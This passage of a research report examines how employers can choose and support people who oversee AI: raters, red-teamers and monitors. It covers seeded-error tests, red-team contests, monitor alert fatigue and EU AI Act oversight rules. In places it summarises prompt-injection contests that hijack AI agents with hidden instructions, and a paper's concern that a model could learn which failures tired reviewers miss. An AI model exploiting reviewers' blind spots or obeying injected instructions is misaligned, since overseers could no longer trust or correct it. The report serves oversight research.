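An employer could screen raters by their experience with AI, their knowledge of the subject, or how many seeded errors they catch in a test. Experience with AI has the weakest support, because none of the studies of programmers found that heavier users caught more errors. The results for knowledge of the subject are mixed but more encouraging. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, and programmers with better Python skills fixed more silent defects, though Kaufman and Murali found no such link.

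A test measures error-catching directly. If an employer hires the top quarter of applicants on some measure, their average catch rate will exceed that of all applicants by about

$$\text{gain} = 1.27 \times r \times \sigma ,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the measure and people's true catch rates, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rates. Suppose applicants catch 40% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Hiring by a background trait with a correlation of 0.3 would raise the average to about 46%. A test with 25 seeded errors would have a correlation of about 0.85 and raise it to 56%. With 100 seeded errors, the average would be only slightly higher, at 58%. Some good applicants would fail the shorter test through bad luck, but it would still improve the group a lot.

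The gain from testing applicants on planted errors carries over to the job only if those errors resemble real ones and the test conditions match those of the job. Raters who will see an AI's suggestions at work should also see them in the test, since the suggestions can change which errors people catch.

Overconfidence is a weaker reason to reject applicants, because overconfident people can still be better judges than others, as in the study of AI-generated video.

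Employers who collect several verdicts on each item could give more weight to the surer raters. If the raters make independent mistakes and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a verdict with a probability $c$ of being right is

$$w = \ln\frac{c}{1-c} .$$

Suppose one rater is 95% sure that an output is faulty, and two others are each 70% sure that it is sound. Weighted by log-odds, the first verdict gets 2.94 and the other two get 0.85 each, or 1.69 together, so the employer should call the output faulty. But if the first rater is right only 80% of the time when claiming 95%, the proper weight is 1.39, and the employer should side with the other two. Weighting by stated confidence therefore gives overconfident raters too much influence.

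An employer can correct for this by replacing each rater's stated confidence with how often that rater has been right in the past at that level of confidence. This requires many items with known answers, and it may not be enough. Shi and colleagues adjusted confidence this way when choosing between raters and an AI model, and gained little. When raters say which of two answers they prefer, there may be no right answer, and weighting by confidence would favour people with strong opinions. Equal weights are a sensible default until an employer has tested something better on its own data.

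Practice is the most promising form of training for raters, judging by the fact-checking study at Google DeepMind. But practice did not stop participants from following an unreliable AI, so training should include items where the AI's suggestion is wrong.

### Red-teamers

Organisations recruit red-teamers in very different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get past its safeguards against harmful requests. Applicants said whether they were beginners, hobbyists or full-time bug-bounty hunters, who earn money by finding flaws. Most of those invited had attacked language models before. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a 2024 exercise in the United States that was instead open to the public and enrolled 457 people. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed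 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them carried out by people. The expertise organisers asked for ranged from none to a professional licence.

Skill varies widely among people who take part in red-teaming contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results of a public contest to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) reports that 72 players, about a third of those in another contest, solved all 11 challenges, while many solved very few. An employer who recruits at random could easily miss the people who find most of the weaknesses. But these results don't show how the best players became good, and some may have spent more time on the contest.

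*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared participants in a hacking contest, who worked with AI, by their self-reported expertise in AI and in such contests. Of those who claimed AI expertise but little contest expertise, 91% completed several challenges, while 85% of those who claimed neither completed at most one. Eight of the ten highest scorers had been to two or fewer earlier contests. However, the participants were using AI to hack rather than testing an AI for weaknesses, so their familiarity may have helped them mainly as users of the tool.

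Experience in conventional computer security may not be enough. PsyPost describes interviews with 28 people who were manipulating language models in December 2022 and January 2023. The researchers concluded that traditional security experts had "very little advantage". ChatGPT had come out only weeks earlier, so hardly anyone had much relevant experience. That lack of advantage might persist, though. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI systems fail in ways that ordinary software does not, so security teams need people with AI-specific skills.

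Familiarity with AI probably matters more for red-teamers than for raters because red-teamers get better feedback. Someone who tries to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions usually sees at once whether it worked, while a rater who approves a subtle mistake may never find out. This explanation is plausible but not established, since none of these contests assigned experience at random.

Other kinds of knowledge can also help people find a model's failures. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from groups that face stereotypes tried to make a model produce harmful output about them. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, and another 14 were ambiguous. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show how much personal experience contributed. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that members of the public can find failures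 that experts wouldn't think of, such as problems in a particular language or culture.

Companies also have less need for red-teamers who just try many attacks. The automated red-teamer in *GPT-Red* (2026) succeeded considerably more often than human red-teamers, but the paper notes that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack. Similarly, one practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that automated tools need experts from different fields to supply the first examples when they are used in a new area.

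*Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* found that rewarding participants for novelty led them to explore new kinds of content, but could also make the task so complicated that they produced less of the highly harmful content they were looking for. An employer might do better to assign different people to different kinds of failure and reward each person for serious findings.

Anyone who compares experienced red-teamers with novices also needs to give both groups the same instructions. Feffer and colleagues varied the instructions in 22,500 automated attacks by the same model. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they defined the harm. People may respond differently from AI attackers, but a team with better instructions could easily look more skilled than it is.

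### When red-teamers find nothing

A red-teamer who finds a failure has proof of it, but one who finds nothing has to judge how much that means. If each independent attempt has a probability $p$ of exposing a failure, the chance of finding nothing in $n$ attempts is

$$P(\text{nothing found}) = (1-p)^n .$$

If a model fails on one in 1,000 red-team attempts, 3,000 attempts have only a 5% chance of finding no failures. That chance rises to 74% if the model fails on one in 10,000, which is still about 100 failures in a million such requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, for any limit on the number of tests, there is a failure rate below which finding no failures can't be informative evidence of safety. A stricter definition of harm can help because it counts borderline answers as failures, which raises the failure rate.

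Real attempts are rarely independent, which makes the problem worse. A red-teamer with a few favourite techniques may try 3,000 variations on them and learn little about anything else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, especially when the red team had limited access or resources.

Familiarity could make people read too much into such a result. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain kind of weakness, and a red-teamer who believes they would find it 80% of the time finds nothing. They should now put the chance of a weakness at

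$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} = 17\% .$$

If they would really find it only 40% of the time, the correct figure is 38%, and overconfidence in their own skill has made them underestimate the risk by more than half. But an experienced person who really is better at finding weaknesses has good reason to be more reassured than a novice.

No published study appears to have measured how confident red-teamers are after finding nothing, or whether experience changes this. A developer could test this by planting weaknesses in some copies of a model and leaving others unaltered. Each red-teamer would attack several copies for a fixed time, then estimate the probability that each still contained an undiscovered weakness. Comparing these estimates with the truth would show whether experienced people find more, are too confident that nothing is left, or both. Until such data exist, red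 teams should report what they tried and for how long, and leave the conclusion about safety to someone who can weigh other evidence.

### Monitors

A monitor's main difficulty is that serious failures are rare. Suppose an AI system scans 100,000 records of agents' work, 100 of which contain misconduct. It flags 90 of these, along with 2% of the harmless records, or about 2,000. Only about 4% of the flags are correct. A monitor who dismissed every flag, each time 96% confident that it was false, would be almost perfectly calibrated but would miss all the misconduct.

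Alert fatigue can arise when people investigate hundreds of false alarms, learn, correctly, that the next one is probably false too, and start to look less closely. Fewer alarms may therefore lead to more detections. A stricter setting might flag 80 real cases instead of 90, along with 200 harmless records. If the monitor then recognised three-quarters of the flagged real cases instead of half, the number caught would rise from 45 to 60. The right setting depends on how people react, so an employer has to test the person and the system together.

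Long runs of success create a similar problem when there are no alarms. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting known errors in the output of AI agents. People who miss the errors would get a break, a different task or more training. The paper also suggests tracking whether review times fall or people stop asking for more information.

Planted errors are the better of these measures. When a monitor disagrees with an agent less often, the monitor may have stopped paying attention or the agent may have improved, and only items with known answers can show which. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such tracking is workplace surveillance that employers could use for other purposes, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking properly. For example, a monitor who knows the employer records review time can leave a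 page open longer.

Breaks and rotation are reasonable but unlikely to be enough. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people were less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session. Even if tiredness caused the whole drop, rest would only restore the early refusal rate of about 17% of testers.

Practice without AI might preserve the skills that monitors need. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, compares such practice to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot. The drop in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres makes the idea plausible but doesn't establish that doctors lost any skill. People who monitor agents could practise by reading some complete records without the AI's alarms or summaries. Their employer would also learn what the alarms miss, and the monitors would learn how well they currently work unaided.

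### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They reason that because developers can't test every sequence of actions an AI agent might take, somebody has to supervise it while it runs. That person is usually also its user. They have to get their own work done while following a fast stream of plans, tool calls and requests for approval, and after a while they approve without reading.

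The agent also does the work that would have kept the user's own skills up. This is a version of what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are when it fails. The most serious failures are often rare and unfamiliar, so handling them requires the skills that the operator has stopped using.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could affect future models. Developers use people's approvals as evidence of success and train on them. If tired users approve anything fluent and easy to skim, training will favour that kind of output, which makes careful checking even less likely. A model could also learn which failures people tend not to notice.

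This is a position paper with no new experiment, and some steps of its argument are better supported than others. There is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands and follow wrong advice. The claim that extended use erodes skill rests on weaker evidence, including self-reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much it affects any model.

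The slogan is also too broad, because most of the argument concerns people who delegate their own work to an agent. A rater who researches claims all day without AI help is practising the relevant skill, and the raters in the fact-checking study seem to have improved. Whether oversight makes people worse probably depends on whether they still do the difficult part themselves and find out when they were wrong.

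Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first point is convincing. The second is less certain, because experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do, which may be a sign of adaptation. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can mislead, which fits the results of the fact-checking study.

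Excluding heavy users of AI from overseeing it would be a mistake, and Mitchell and colleagues don't propose it. Nobody has shown that newcomers catch more errors. Excluding experienced people would also remove those most likely to know how to provoke a failure, and perhaps the editors who can recognise AI-written text. This knowledge is less clearly useful for catching hidden errors.

Employers can use what experienced users know without assuming that they are good reviewers. They could ask heavy users to list the failures they have seen, invent realistic errors for tests and attack new systems. Heavy users who will approve work should take the same seeded-error test as everyone else. It also makes sense to follow Mitchell and colleagues' advice that nobody should oversee output from which they benefit. A developer who needs an agent's code to meet a deadline has a reason to approve it,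 however much they know about AI.

### Mixed teams and independent first judgments

Combining people with different backgrounds could catch errors that either would miss. Suppose an experienced AI user catches 50% of errors and a subject expert who is new to AI catches 40%. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 70\% .$$

If the employer instead pairs two experienced users who each catch 50% but have similar blind spots, so that the second catches only a fifth of what the first misses, together they catch 60%. The weaker reviewer adds more than the second experienced user because the weaker reviewer's mistakes differ from the first user's. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a similar case for red teams, arguing that technical staff are best placed to look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, ethicists for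 problems with values, and domain specialists for effects in the real world.

These numbers are only an illustration, and no experiment described here compared mixed teams with uniform ones on catching an AI's errors. A team can also lose its advantage if members defer to the person who claims to know most about AI. Each member should record a verdict before hearing the others, because a second reviewer who just agrees with the first adds no independent judgment.

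Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people write down their own view before seeing the AI agent's recommendation. Doing this for every decision would take time and remove much of the benefit of using AI. An employer could require it for high-stakes decisions and a random sample of the rest, which would also show how often seeing the AI's answer changes people's minds.

### What the EU AI Act requires

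The European Union's AI Act has separate rules on AI literacy and human oversight. They apply to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use those systems in their work.

| | Who must act | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, with softer wording from 2026 |
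| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

The original Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required organisations to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations now have to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new texts, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lawmakers explain in the regulation that strict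 duties didn't suit every organisation and were a burden for smaller companies in particular. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *AI literacy* that the Act doesn't set any standard training.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the oversight rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education and criminal justice, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws. Both articles concern systems in use, and the Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so the articles will matter more for monitors and reviewers than for the raters and red-teamers who work on a model before its release.

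The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires something close to independent judgments. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under the law. If each person would wrongly confirm one false match in five, the two checks would let through one in 25 if they were independent, but still one in five if the second person always followed the first.

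### Did lawmakers assume that literacy improves oversight?

EU lawmakers did, to some extent, treat AI literacy as a qualification for overseeing AI. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to be competent and trained, and Recital 91 on ai-act-law.eu, which explains the rule, says that competence includes "an adequate level of AI literacy". Literacy alone is not enough, because overseers also need authority, support and a system that they can effectively oversee. Lawmakers also defined AI literacy as skills, knowledge and understanding, so confidence in one's own abilities does not meet the definition by itself.

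A record of how many seeded errors each overseer caught would be much better evidence of competence than a completed course and a self-rating questionnaire, which an organisation might otherwise keep as proof of compliance. Self-ratings are almost unrelated to tested literacy, and none of the training trials established that teaching people facts about AI alone helps them catch its errors.

The requirement to remain aware of automation bias has a similar weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe it is the first explicit mention of a cognitive bias in EU law. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, they point out that the causes of this bias include how an organisation arranges the work, whereas Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness. Awareness may also achieve little. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, most people noticed that the AI made mistakes and many still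 copied them, though a one-sentence warning reduced the errors.

Regulators will also find it hard to tell whether the rules work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier add that it can be difficult or impossible to say what the unbiased decision would have been in a real case. They suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and how people interact with AI.

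Those standards could go further by having deployers test their overseers on cases with known answers, under normal working conditions. The World Economic Forum article similarly proposes that the rules require reviewers to show they can override a system, not just be present. Its reason is that the Act largely treats the relationship between human competence and machine capability as stable. An overseer who passed a test in 2027 might be unable to check a replacement system a year later, so deployers would have to repeat the test whenever the system changes substantially.
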